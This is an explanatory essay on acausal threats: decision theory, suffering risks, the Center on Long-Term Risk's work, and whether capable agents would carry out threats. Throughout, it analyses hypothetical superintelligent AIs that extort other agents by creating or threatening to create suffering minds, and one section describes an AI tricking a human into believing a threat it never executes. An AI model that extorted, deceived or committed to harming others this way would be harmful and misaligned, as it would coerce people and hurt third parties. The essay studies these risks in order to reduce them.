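# Executed acausal threats as a source of astronomical suffering

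## What acausal threats are and what carrying one out means

An acausal threat is a threat between agents that cannot affect or observe one another. It can work only through each side's prediction of the other's policy. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Much of the discussion has been among people who expect artificial intelligence to produce agents far better than humans at predicting each other. Some of them fear that such agents will carry out threats, which could cause suffering on a cosmic scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that tries to prevent large-scale future suffering, listed "acausal safety" among its lines of work in its 2025 review. Most published research, however, concerns agents that can deal with each other directly, and an ordinary threat between such agents is the easiest place to start.

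### An ordinary threat

Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives a simple example of a threat. Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500. She tells Bob she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat, or drops it when Bob refuses | $10,000 | $10,000 |
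| Bob concedes | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Alice is the threatener and Bob is the target. Her demand is the $1,000, and paying it would be his concession. If he refuses and she presses the button, she executes the threat, which costs her $500.

Baumann points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that the order of moves matters. Alice decides whether to threaten and how much to ask for, Bob concedes or refuses, and then Alice either follows through or doesn't. By then she has nothing to gain from following through, since pressing the button would leave her with $9,500 instead of $10,000. If Bob expects her to reason like this, he can safely refuse. Alice therefore needs a commitment that binds her (or a successor she builds) to press the button if Bob refuses, and Bob has to believe in it.

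Baumann separates threats from trade by comparing each with a default in which both parties simply pursue their own goals. A trade leaves both better off than that default, whereas a threatener proposes to make the target worse off. Payoffs alone don't show this difference, because in a threat, as in haggling, both sides prefer a payment to the worst outcome. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) includes the same condition in its description of threats: the threatener announces a harmful act in which it would otherwise have no interest. In the paper's example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If he stays, she may waste the money only to hurt him. The default is not always easy to identify. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an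 emergency counts as extortion if the default is how a pure egoist would behave, but Baumann admits that one could just as well call it a trade.

### Taking the contact away

In the acausal case, no signal can pass between Alice and Bob. *Acausal trade*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this thinking began, suggests agents so far apart that light from one can never reach the other, or agents in separate branches of a quantum multiverse. Alice can no longer announce anything to Bob, show him her commitment, touch his money or see whether he has paid. Bob cannot send her anything or retaliate. Neither has a reputation with the other to protect, and no third party can enforce a bargain.

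The content of the threat has to change too, because Alice can act only in her own region. She must threaten something that Bob minds wherever it happens, and Bob's concession must be something he can do in his own region and that Alice values without ever seeing it. Such preferences are quite common. As LessWrong notes, people care about strangers in distant countries and even about the sufferings of the long dead. Suppose Bob wants as little suffering as possible anywhere, and Alice wants as much as possible of a certain crystal. Alice might adopt the policy of creating suffering minds unless Bob turns part of his matter into that crystal.

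What remains of the interaction goes roughly as follows.

1. Each agent estimates how likely it is that an agent like the other exists. Neither has direct evidence, so each must reason from what kinds of minds tend to arise. A superintelligence might infer that there are others, because intelligence is useful for almost any goal.
2. Alice models Bob. She wants to know what he would do if he believed that she spares agents who concede and executes against agents who refuse.
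3. Bob models Alice. He asks whether she really holds such a policy, and whether she would still hold it if agents like him never conceded.
4. Each settles on a policy and acts on it at home. Bob makes the crystal or does not, and Alice creates the suffering or does not, according to what she predicts about Bob.

In an acausal threat, Alice presses the button because she predicts that Bob refuses, whereas in an ordinary threat she would have seen him refuse. Her prediction may be wrong, so Bob could concede and Alice could carry out the threat anyway, without either of them ever finding out.

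Bob's model of Alice must contain her model of Bob, and so on, which raises a worry about regress. The forum post *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes the researcher Andrew Critch at length. He argues that agents would avoid the regress by writing proofs about one another, which takes far less computation than running simulations inside simulations. Others expect agents to use looser model-based reasoning, or a mixture of the two.

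Even perfect prediction would not determine whether a threat succeeds. Baumann imagines two agents, Alice and Bob, who can read each other's source code. Alice might foresee that Bob would refuse, and so never threaten him. But it seems just as plausible that Bob would foresee Alice's commitment to following through, and give in. Baumann finds no obvious solution. The same problem arises when the agents cannot communicate, because it depends on prediction rather than communication, though Bob may find it much harder to check a commitment that he can only infer.

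### Three ways of deciding

How much weight either agent should give to the other's predictions depends on its own decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present the main theories as variations on one rule: choose the action with the highest expected value. The theories differ in what else an agent should imagine changing when it imagines acting differently.

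An agent that follows causal decision theory counts only what its action brings about. Formally, it maximises E(V | do(act = a)), the expectation of the value V after setting the action to a and updating only what that action causally affects. Nothing Bob does can affect Alice's region, so a causal Bob would use up resources and gain nothing by making the crystal, and he makes none. A causal Alice has no reason to carry out her threat either, because doing so would use up resources and change nothing on Bob's side. By contrast, when agents are in contact and one makes an ordinary threat, Baumann expects a causal agent to give in if it finds the threat credible enough.

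Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act a that maximises E(V | act = a), the value it would expect on learning that it had done a. Bob's choice is evidence about any accurate prediction of it, and so about Alice, but what it suggests depends on what kind of threatener he thinks she is. If he thinks that most Alices punish refusal regardless of what they predict, refusing is bad news and he concedes. If he thinks they threaten only agents they expect to pay, refusing is good news because it suggests that nobody targeted him. Critics argue that this reasoning leaves an agent open to manipulation. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a truthful predictor knows whether a house has termites and sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000 if either the house is clean and the owner will pay, or it is infested and the owner will not. Paying cannot affect the termites, but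 an evidential agent pays because paying is evidence that the house is clean.

Updateless decision theory tells an agent to follow the policy that would have been best to adopt before it learned its situation. Functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, is a close relative, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats updatelessness as one of its features. An agent using functional decision theory asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output, and assumes that every accurate prediction of that procedure would change too. An updateless Bob may therefore refuse even a threat he believes, reasoning that agents who refuse attract fewer threats. But Alice can reason the same way. If a policy of executing threats against refusers looked best at the outset, she will carry it out even at a loss, without any device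 to bind her. Baumann suggests, however, that an agent that does not yet know whether it will be threatener or target, and that expects others to reason as it does, might do best to renounce threats altogether.

The theories recommend different actions in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret and cost both parties $1,000,000 unless the victim pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and the victim then receives a letter. Causal and evidential agents pay, because the program is already running and $1,000 is the smaller loss. The functional agent refuses, so it never receives the letter if the blackmailer predicts perfectly. Suppose she wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average, against $1,000 for paying, so the functional agent still refuses,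 even after receiving the letter, when refusing means losing $1,000,000. If she makes this error more than once in a thousand times, paying becomes the cheaper policy.

The letter is a form of contact, so this is not an acausal threat in the strict sense. Removing the letter would matter a good deal to the evidential agent, which paid because it knew the program was running, but little to the functional agent, which treated the letter's arrival as one more thing that depended on its policy.

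So an acausal threat could influence an agent only if the agent lets non-causal connections guide its choices, cares about what happens beyond its reach, and has something the threatener wants. According to LessWrong, acausal trade similarly requires that the weaker party be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger.

The hardest requirement is that the target must know enough about the threatener. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reproduces a 2014 statement in which Yudkowsky described this requirement. He was discussing Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to build it. A blackmailer would prefer to be believed without spending anything on punishment, so the target has a reason to concede only if it can tell a threatener that would really carry out the threat from one that only wants to seem as if it would.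 Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth knew enough to become a target even by trying. That seems a good reason for humans not to worry, but it is much less reassuring about advanced AI systems, which might have the knowledge that humans lack, as one commenter on the post objected.

### Where executed threats fit among risks of suffering

The fear about executed threats is part of a wider concern about s-risks, short for suffering risks. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses a 2016 definition by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor: "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". LessWrong's entry on the subject sets the threshold at suffering that vastly exceeds all that has ever existed on Earth, and Baumann sets it at several orders of magnitude more than exists now. All of these definitions set a high bar. Baumann, for example, does not count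 factory farming as an s-risk, even though humans were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat by 2020.

Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) sorts s-risks by cause. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of an agent pursuing some other goal. For example, a civilisation might run vast numbers of research simulations containing beings that can suffer. (Philosophers dispute whether a mind that runs as a computation can suffer.) In an agential s-risk, an agent causes suffering on purpose; the clearest example is a sadist with very powerful technology. Natural s-risks can arise without any powerful agent; for example, wild animals might be living miserable lives on a great many planets.

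Executed threats are agential s-risks, as Baumann classifies them. They are unusual in that class because the threatener need not have anything against the victims. DiGiovanni observes that AIs in conflict might create terrible outcomes as a tactic even if none of them wants harm for its own sake. Acausal threats can also create incidental s-risks. Baumann mentions that an AI might simulate other agents to predict them, and if those simulations can suffer, predicting them this way does harm even if nobody carries out a threat.

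A threat does one kind of damage when the victim concedes and another when it is carried out. If Bob concedes, he gives Alice $1,000 and they still own $20,000 between them. If Alice presses the button, $10,500 disappears and neither is better off. When the two have no contact, Bob concedes by turning some of his matter into crystal. How bad that is depends on what Alice wants and on what Bob would otherwise have done with the matter. If Alice carries out the threat, she brings about an outcome she picked because Bob would hate it. The suffering then exists in her region, where nothing Bob does afterwards can relieve it.

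Giving in still has a drawback beyond the concession itself. Baumann worries that giving in to an ordinary threat encourages others to threaten the same target. When no signal can pass between the agents, others can't observe that Bob gave in, but any agent able to predict that he would has the same incentive to threaten him.

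## The case that executed threats could be a leading source of future suffering

Some researchers believe that executed threats could cause a large part of all future suffering. They are concerned with expected suffering, which is the amount of suffering in each possible future, weighted by its probability and added up. They don't usually claim that such threats are likely. But if a future with a one-in-a-thousand chance contains a million times as much suffering as any of the others, it adds about a thousand times as much to the total as all the others together.

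The view comes mainly from people who hold suffering-focused ethics, moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering, especially when it is intense. DiGiovanni identifies two assumptions behind their focus on worst cases. The first is that a few factors account for much of the expected suffering, and executed threats may be one of them. The second is that the worst futures are so bad that replacing one with a middling future prevents far more suffering than replacing a middling future with one that has none.

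### How the concern developed

Nick Bostrom wrote in one sentence of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of AI that far outperforms humans, that an AI might threaten to mistreat simulated minds, or commit to rewarding them, to influence agents outside it. The sentence closes a discussion of "mind crime", his term for moral harm that an AI does inside its own computations. His main example is an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations of people to learn about human psychology, then destroys them when they are no longer useful. Bostrom does not discuss there whether the AI would carry out its threat, or how the danger compares with others. He also does not specify whether the outside agents can communicate with the AI, so the remark could cover acausal threats as well as ordinary ones. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary for an online reading group from the same year,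 lists blackmail among an AI's possible reasons for simulating minds and refers readers to Adam Elga for more.

The Foundational Research Institute, a Berlin group that later became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), developed the idea further from 2016. According to CLR's *Research*, an annotated list of publications, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals, a way of deflecting threats, in an unpublished 2016 text. In the same list, Daniel Kokotajlo traces the problem of "commitment races", in which agents rush to bind themselves as early as possible, back to at least that year.

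*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) includes a passage from a 2016 work by Gloor in which an AI blackmails other agents by creating minds and mistreating them, or threatening to. Bostrom had mentioned only the threat. The paper also suggests that whole civilisations might create suffering on purpose to extort agents who want to reduce it. Soon afterwards, Baumann looked for ways to avoid the worst outcomes if agents carried out such threats.

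By 2019, conflict involving advanced AI was the Center on Long-Term Risk's main subject. The group held three workshops that year, one of which brought together 21 researchers from organisations that included DeepMind and OpenAI. The strongest statement of the concern appears in its *Our plans for 2020*. *Our plans for 2020* quotes a research agenda by Jesse Clifton, who wrote that strategic threats by powerful AIs, or by humans with AI assistance, "against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". Such threats target something that altruists care about, so carrying them out harms third parties.

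Clifton's reasons were that strategic threats have endangered civilisation before, as in the Cold War, and that advanced AI may greatly increase the damage they can do. The Cold War is an ambiguous precedent, though, because the nuclear powers threatened each other for decades without carrying out the threat people feared most. The plans mention acausal reasoning only as one topic in the foundations of rational agency, so the claim about expected suffering seems to be mainly about agents that can interact directly.

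In 2024, Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* described CLR's primary concern more broadly, as suffering that advanced AIs create deliberately during conflict with one another. This includes executed threats, but also harm done out of spite or revenge. The agenda proposed measuring traits in present-day models that might lead to such conflict, including tendencies to make large threats, escalate, punish wrongdoers disproportionately and gamble with resources. It deals with systems that interact, although an inclination to punish could also affect how an agent responds to someone it can only model. Taylor was fairly uncertain whether findings about present models would apply to much more powerful ones, and CLR has since replaced this agenda with newer ones.

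### The argument in five premises

Neither statement of priorities sets out the full reasoning. Put together from these works, it goes roughly like this:

1. A threatener picks an outcome that the target very much wants to avoid.
2. If the target cares about suffering, the threatener will therefore threaten to create suffering.
3. The threatener designs this suffering to be as bad as possible in the target's eyes, whereas suffering that arises as a by-product has no such design behind it.
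4. The agents may control cosmic resources, and so may threaten and cause harm on a cosmic scale.
5. Some threats fail, and threateners carry some of those out.

If all five premises hold, executed threats could add a great deal to expected suffering even if they are rare. The argument also assumes that simulated beings can suffer, because a threatener could probably create so many victims only by simulating them.

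A threatener wants a harm that it can cause with few resources and that the target strongly wants to prevent, as when Alice could spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000. Creating suffering may meet both conditions. Sotala and Gloor argue that nearly all plausible value systems give some weight to avoiding suffering on a vast scale, so the threat would have some force against many different agents. It would have the most force against agents with suffering-focused values. Sotala and Gloor describe the intuition that no amount of happiness can make up for torture-level suffering. An agent that accepted this would give up any amount of happiness to prevent such suffering, and a threatener who knew that could demand a lot.

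An agent that wants only paperclips would not care about suffering, so a threatener would do better to threaten its paperclips. As DiGiovanni notes, most possible goals give no weight to suffering. The argument therefore requires at least one powerful agent that cares about suffering. Developers who succeed in giving an AI humane values also make it a possible target for this kind of threat.

*ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), objects that most people would dismiss a threat to simulated beings. It adds that anyone who took the threat seriously would probably also have a family, a career and a body, all of which are easier to threaten. This seems right about humans, but an AI with impartial values might have none of these things.

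The third premise, about design, most clearly separates threats from other causes of suffering. Factory farming hurts animals because it is a cheap way to produce meat. Sotala and Gloor report an argument by West that people are "not evil, just lazy" and will stop causing such suffering once a more efficient method is available, such as growing meat from cell cultures. That is a reason for hope about suffering that is a by-product. But a threat works because of the suffering, so no better production method would make it unnecessary.

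Sotala and Gloor also discuss Carl Shulman's argument about what advanced civilisations might do with spare resources. Some might arrange matter to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and others might do the same for suffering. If the two are equally easy to produce, even a weak general bias towards kindness would leave more pleasure than suffering. Sotala and Gloor reply that a civilisation might create optimised suffering to extort others. Extortion would give even a civilisation with no taste for cruelty a reason to create suffering. This is a good reason to expect more suffering than Shulman's argument alone suggests, though it doesn't show that suffering would outweigh pleasure.

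"As bad as possible" is probably too strong, however. A threatener that may have to follow through wants to use few resources, and it gains nothing from threatening more harm than it needs to win the concession. It has a reason to choose the harm its target would dislike most for the resources used, but not always a reason to make that harm large. If the target doubts the threat, the threatener might still threaten a larger harm to compensate.

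The premise about cosmic resources has more support. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity might eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. DiGiovanni argues that AI could use resources on this scale because it can copy itself, surpass human problem-solving and keep its goals stable for a very long time. These points show what a threatener could do, but they leave open what share of its resources it would set aside for punishing a target that refused. An agent with other uses for those resources might set aside very little.

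The argument also depends on some threats failing, since no threat would produce the suffering if every target conceded or nobody made threats. DiGiovanni accepts that AIs in conflict would have a reason to avoid outcomes that are worse for all of them, but argues that the known causes of war between rational humans would apply to AIs too. One such cause, which appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of research, is that one side may wrongly believe the other is bluffing about a nuclear attack. So it is at least possible for a threat between capable agents to fail and for the threatener to carry it out. This doesn't show how often it would happen, but the argument needs only that the frequency is not negligible.

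These works contain fairly detailed arguments that astronomical suffering is possible, that most value systems have reason to prevent it and that AIs might fight damaging conflicts, but only brief arguments that extortion would lead agents to create optimised suffering. The claim that executed threats would be among the *largest* sources of suffering is still unsupported. Defending it would require comparing threats with by-products, malice and natural suffering, and neither the 2020 plans nor Taylor's agenda includes that comparison. Clifton's wording ("may be among") is suitably cautious.

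### What changes when the agents have no contact

Bob could face many more threateners in the acausal version, because a threatener wouldn't have to be able to reach him. It would only have to model him and want something he can do. Perhaps only a few powerful agents will ever share Bob's part of the universe, but if the universe is very large, or if there are many universes, the number of agents that meet those conditions could be enormous.

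Altruistic agents may have a particular reason to take these distant agents into account. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by William MacAskill and colleagues, concerns an altruist who is unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is correct. As the Center on Long-Term Risk explains, on the evidential view many similar agents decide as the altruist does, which multiplies the stakes of the choice. The altruist should therefore follow the evidential theory even while thinking it less likely to be true. An agent convinced by this argument would let non-causal connections guide its choices, which is one of the things an acausal threat requires of its target. If many agents similar to Alice adopt the same policy of punishing refusal, a mistake in that policy would be repeated wherever they exist.

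When there are many threateners, their demands can also conflict. If a thousand agents each want Bob to turn all of his matter into something different, he can satisfy at most one of them. They might all foresee this and leave him alone. But if they committed to their threats without considering one another, they might punish him for failing to meet demands that he could never have met. A larger population of agents could also include some that want to cooperate with Bob, so we cannot tell from its size alone whether he would be better or worse off.

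The agents also cannot negotiate. When Alice and Bob are in contact, he can offer her $500 instead of $1,000, ask what she wants or propose a mediator. Without contact, each must infer the other's demands and offers from a model, and Bob may fail to concede only because he guessed the wrong demand. He also can't change his mind and tell Alice to stop. In an ordinary conflict, the threatener could harm a few victims first and wait for a response, but a distant Alice will never receive a response that could correct a mistake.

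The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) appears to take high-stakes errors in acausal trade seriously. In 2025, it prepared shorter versions of an internal "overseer's manual" on preventing them. It also published a post on how AIs might need to be "wiser" to avoid them.

Without contact, the premise about cosmic resources holds almost unchanged, since a distant agent may well control its own region. It is less certain that Alice would threaten suffering, because she has to infer what Bob cares about without ever observing him. Suffering may still be a reasonable guess if nearly all value systems disvalue it, as Sotala and Gloor argue. But the objection that easier threats are available loses much of its force, because Alice cannot reach Bob's family, career or body.

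The premise about design is weaker for a similar reason. Alice can tailor the suffering only to her model of Bob, and she can't try out a small threat to see how he reacts.

The premise that threats sometimes fail and are then carried out is weakened most when the threats are acausal. If Alice reasons only causally, she would never carry out an acausal threat. Other kinds of agent might, but they may decide that a threat Bob cannot verify is not worth adopting, which would mean fewer threats. The threats they did adopt might fail more often, because both sides would be guessing. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and published arguments about bluffing between states do not settle it.

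### Why so little is in print

The public literature on this danger is very small, although its proponents rank it so high. Bostrom gave threats against simulated minds one sentence, and Sotala and Gloor gave deliberate extortion a few. Much of the other work has circulated privately. In 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk shared nine internal articles and working papers with workshop participants. Its 2025 review describes research on when and how to intervene against s-risks, and much of that research is also not public.

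One reason people give is that publicity might make threats more likely. *ASI Already Knows About Torture* reports a worry that open discussion could "give an ASI ideas" or otherwise encourage a future system to extort people by threatening astronomical suffering. The post rejects this worry because threats of torment are thousands of years old, drug cartels and authoritarian regimes use them now, and a superintelligence would think of them without help and would already have read the whole internet. It adds that a small closed circle is unlikely to solve such a complex problem, so the benefits of involving more people outweigh a small risk.

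A commenter on the post partly disagreed, saying that the arguments had some merit but that there were plausible replies to them, and recommended keeping roughly the current level of caution. Publishing is also hard to undo. If several people each consider whether to release something dangerous, the one who most underestimates the danger may release it for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The commenter therefore advised anyone with doubts to discuss them privately first with people who were more worried. The post's author replied that private conversations had already taken place without producing a convincing counterargument.

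For ordinary threats, the author's argument seems stronger. An AI capable of threatening whole civilisations is unlikely to need a forum post to learn about extortion. With acausal threats, however, secrecy might serve a different purpose, because an agent can become a target only if it knows enough about the threatener. One hypothesis that *Worrying less about acausal extortion* offers distressed readers is that thinking about the subject is more likely to make them vulnerable than to protect them. If so, silence would protect possible targets by keeping them ignorant, though it probably would not protect a superintelligence that could work out the theory itself.

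The silence has other explanations besides fear of encouraging threats. In its plans for 2020, CLR admitted that it was satisfied with its internal drafts but had fallen short of its goals for written output. It also had no lead researcher with academic experience. Its new guidelines for writing about pessimistic views of the future recommended more nuance and more care about possible misunderstandings, partly so that people who came to share its priorities would also share its commitment against violence.

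Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished work contains better arguments than the published work. They also cannot take the public debate as a fair sample of informed opinion. As the commenter pointed out, arguing publicly about whether a topic is dangerous usually involves discussing it, so the people most worried tend to stay out of the debate.

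## The case that capable agents would rarely carry out threats

Carrying out a threat uses resources to produce something the target hates and the threatener usually doesn't want for its own sake. Many people who expect AI to become extremely capable therefore doubt that it would often carry out threats. They make three separate arguments: nobody has a reason to threaten a target known to refuse; a threatener would only pretend to carry out a threat if the target couldn't check; and agents reasoning about one another from a distance may settle on norms that exclude threats.

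### Refusing as a policy

Alice gains from threatening to destroy Bob's money only if he gives in. If she knows he never will, she can either drop the threat, which leaves her where she started, or carry it out and lose $500. She therefore has no reason to threaten him, and Bob loses nothing by having a policy of refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way about mechanical blackmail, in which the blackmailer sends the letter only if they expect the agent to pay.

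Flat refusal is a poor way to bargain because it also rules out good deals. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, quotes a gentler rule from Yudkowsky. An agent starts with the split it considers fair, say 100 points each. If the other side holds out for more, the agent will settle for 98 points for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98, and so on. Two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness will reach a deal and lose only a little. Neither can profit by holding out, because each step also leaves the one holding out with fewer points.

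The argument from refusal depends on Alice accurately predicting that Bob will refuse. If she gets this wrong even occasionally, refusing may leave him worse off than conceding. When they are in contact, Bob can help her predict his response by announcing his policy, building a reputation for it or showing her his source code. He can do none of this if he is too far away to reach her, and she may not even be able to tell him apart from similar agents. Suppose she can model only the class of agents he belongs to, and expects nine in ten of them to concede. She might then threaten the whole class and carry out a tenth of the harm, to match the tenth she expects to refuse. Bob's own refusal would not protect him unless most agents like him refused too.

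DiGiovanni's reply applies even if the prediction is perfect. Bob expects Alice to choose her best response to his policy, but he doesn't choose his own policy that way. He refuses whatever she does, because otherwise she could exploit him. Alice may reason the same way and commit to punishing refusal whatever Bob's policy is, because she expects many agents to give in to someone who won't back down. Then neither adjusts to the other, and she carries out the threat. DiGiovanni considers the belief that the other side will adjust to be the most important mistake he discusses, because it is so common.

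Updateless decision theory does not remove the problem. If two updateless agents both ignore what they know of each other's demands, so as not to weaken their own position, they are in effect playing Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each has a reason to drive straight on to the extent that it expects the other to swerve, and nothing guarantees that they start with the same expectations. Both will regret a crash, but the policy that led to it may still have looked best beforehand. (A related problem, the race to commit first, comes up later.)

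Bob would have a better case if all capable agents shared a decision theory. He could then reason that his decision to refuse threats and make none was in effect Alice's decision too. DiGiovanni doubts that agents would be so alike. They might face high-stakes bargaining before they were capable enough to converge on the best methods. Two agents can also accept the same theory as an ideal and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. And the best way to bargain depends on the other party, so agents with different histories may learn different methods. This seems even more likely for agents who evolved or were built in regions that have never had contact.

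An agent might reject even Yudkowsky's gentler rule. DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Friendly, which has humane values, and another called Clippy, which does not. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down from a fight. If Clippy agrees to the rule, Friendly will know that the worst conflict can no longer happen and may demand more, so Clippy declines. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if it had believed something else. That is hard even for AIs that can inspect each other, and a distant Clippy would have no proof to inspect.

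DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and he thinks extreme demands would be unusual because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. But he objects to how confidently others reach the same conclusion. Agents' known refusal to give in to threats is a good reason to expect fewer of them, but that confidence matters because the earlier argument about expected suffering needs only a few failures if the stakes are large enough.

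### Pretending to execute

Once Alice has predicted that Bob will refuse, she gains nothing by creating the suffering. If they were neighbours, Bob or her next target might notice that she had backed down, but a distant Bob will never find out. Alice would therefore rather have a reputation for executing threats than actually execute them. In a forum discussion of acausal extortion, one participant argued that a superintelligence does best to trick a human into believing the threat and then use no resources to carry it out, since the human could not tell the difference. The participant recalled someone objecting to Soares that a superintelligence might still follow through if there were a small chance that punishment was worthwhile, and asking whether it could really push that chance below something like one in 10^24. Soares reportedly said flatly that it could.

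This argument works much better for acausal threats than for ordinary ones, where other agents may be watching. But it requires Bob to predict Alice poorly, whereas the argument from refusal requires Alice to predict Bob well. Both conditions hold if Alice is far more intelligent than Bob, as a superintelligence would be compared with a human. Two superintelligences would probably predict each other about equally well. If they predicted each other accurately, Bob would know that Alice was pretending. If they didn't, he could not rely on her knowing that he would refuse.

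The argument could still hold if both agents used causal decision theory, since a causal Alice would never carry out an acausal threat and a causal Bob would never give in to one. An updateless Alice is more worrying. If she thinks Bob's prediction depends on her actual policy, she can't expect to fool him by only pretending that she would carry out the threat.

Acausal trade faces the same difficulty. If Alice and Bob have each agreed to make something the other values, each would prefer to be believed without spending the resources to make it. So anyone who thinks distant superintelligences could trade must also think they can tell real policies from fake ones, and it would be odd to assume that they lose this ability when the policy is a threat. One relevant difference is that both partners in a trade benefit from understanding each other, whereas the target of a threat may do better by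 not examining the threatener too closely.

How often agents would pretend thus depends partly on how many of them are causal. DiGiovanni disputes that non-causal agents will end up with most of the resources, even though supporters of non-causal theories often say that such agents "win". A causal agent can commit in advance to a policy that it foresees will benefit it, and some training algorithms favour causal behaviour. His argument is a reason to worry less about acausal threats. A causal Alice might commit to punishing a neighbour who can see the commitment and respond, but she has no such reason to commit against someone she cannot affect.

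### Norms between distant civilisations

Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, thinks that people have paid too much attention to dealings between pairs of civilisations. He argues that a civilisation would do better to work out what the "acausal economy" as a whole values and produce that, because many others would then reward it simultaneously. It can also influence what the others value or tolerate, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade ("embargoes"). He expects this to produce norms rather like ordinary human ones.

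Critch says very little about threats in the post. He mentions the basilisk in passing, as an example of a partner who might treat us badly, and says that dwelling on the worst possible trades is not a good way to make good ones. He also says that acausal considerations push somewhat towards nonviolence, cooperation and mercy. A norm against threats would be a natural extension of this view, but he does not argue that distant agents would refrain from extortion.

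Critch's technical support for norms comes from a result in logic called Payor's Lemma, which he uses to show that agents can rely on each other's reasoning without an infinite regress. Let x stand for "everyone keeps the norm", and write □ for "it is provable that". The lemma concerns agents for whom □(□x → x) → x holds. In words, they keep the norm if they can prove that its being provable would make it true. The derivation takes six steps:

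1. If x is true, then "if x is provable, x is true" is true as well.
2. So if x is provable, the quoted statement in step 1 is also provable.
3. By assumption, everyone keeps the norm if that statement is provable.
4. Together, steps 2 and 3 give "if x is provable, x is true".
5. Steps 1 to 4 are a proof of that statement, so it is provable.
6. By step 3, everyone keeps the norm.

The lemma would work just as well if x stood for "everyone gives in to threats", provided that the agents satisfied the corresponding assumption. So it shows how a norm could support itself, but we need another argument to work out which norm to expect.

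Critch suggests norms for respecting boundaries, such as skin, fences and national borders, by crossing them only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Under such a norm, a civilisation should get our consent before filling our surroundings with copies of itself. An acausal threat, however, crosses no border, because Alice creates the suffering entirely within her own region. The norm would rule out her threat only if it also protected the minds she creates or covered attempts to coerce someone from afar. Critch's examples don't make clear whether it does either.

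*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) offers another way to identify shared norms, which is to consider what answer a very diverse population of civilisations would most often give to a moral question if they all knew they were trying to give the same answer. Similarly, two people who had to meet in Paris without having arranged a place or time would probably both choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. The civilisations seem more likely to answer that extortion is bad than that it is good. But the essay distinguishes what agents would say in such a game from what is good, and it treats verdicts like "lying is bad" as one consideration among others. A civilisation could give the expected answer about extortion and still practise it when the gains looked large enough.

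Self-interested agents would obey a norm against threats only if each gained more from being safe from threats, and from keeping its trading partners, than it could gain by threatening others. A review of *Acausal normalcy* points out that agents with less to fear will find this less compelling. The crystal-maker from the earlier example may be one of them. It wants only more crystal, so the worst a distant agent can do is make none, as most agents would have done anyway. An agent that hates suffering, however, can always be threatened with more of it. The crystal-maker could therefore gain a good deal from making threats while having little to lose from receiving them.

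A reader of *Acausal normalcy* on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly expects more powerful agents to be less interested in cooperation. The reader adds that powerful agents may not know how their power compares with that of others, and that others may punish them for breaking norms even when doing so leaves the punishers worse off. Punishment is harder to arrange without contact because nobody can see who has broken the norm, so an embargo would have to rely on predictions about who makes threats.

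It is also unclear who belongs to this society. One commenter suggested that most of the acausal economy might consist of unaligned AIs that other civilisations created by accident, and asked why its members would have norms at all when they could merge their values into one goal. Critch replied that merging is risky because an agent might exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share, so the agents would first need norms about how to merge. This answer is reasonable, but it also describes a way for aggressive agents to exploit the others. Critch also strongly suspects that AIs would not discover and obey acausal norms automatically. His argument gives some reason to hope that threats would be unusual among distant agents, but much less reason to count on it.

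### What current language models favour

Since so much depends on how agents make decisions, researchers have begun to ask which decision theories today's AI systems prefer. Many of the tests use variants of Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed. Evidential and functional decision theory recommend taking only the closed box, or "one-boxing".

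Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors built the main dataset of such questions, now known as DTBench. It has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The main finding in 2024, according to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026), was that more capable models were more likely to one-box. Every model one-boxed in an informal test in June 2025, and the title of the 2026 post reports the same result for newer models.

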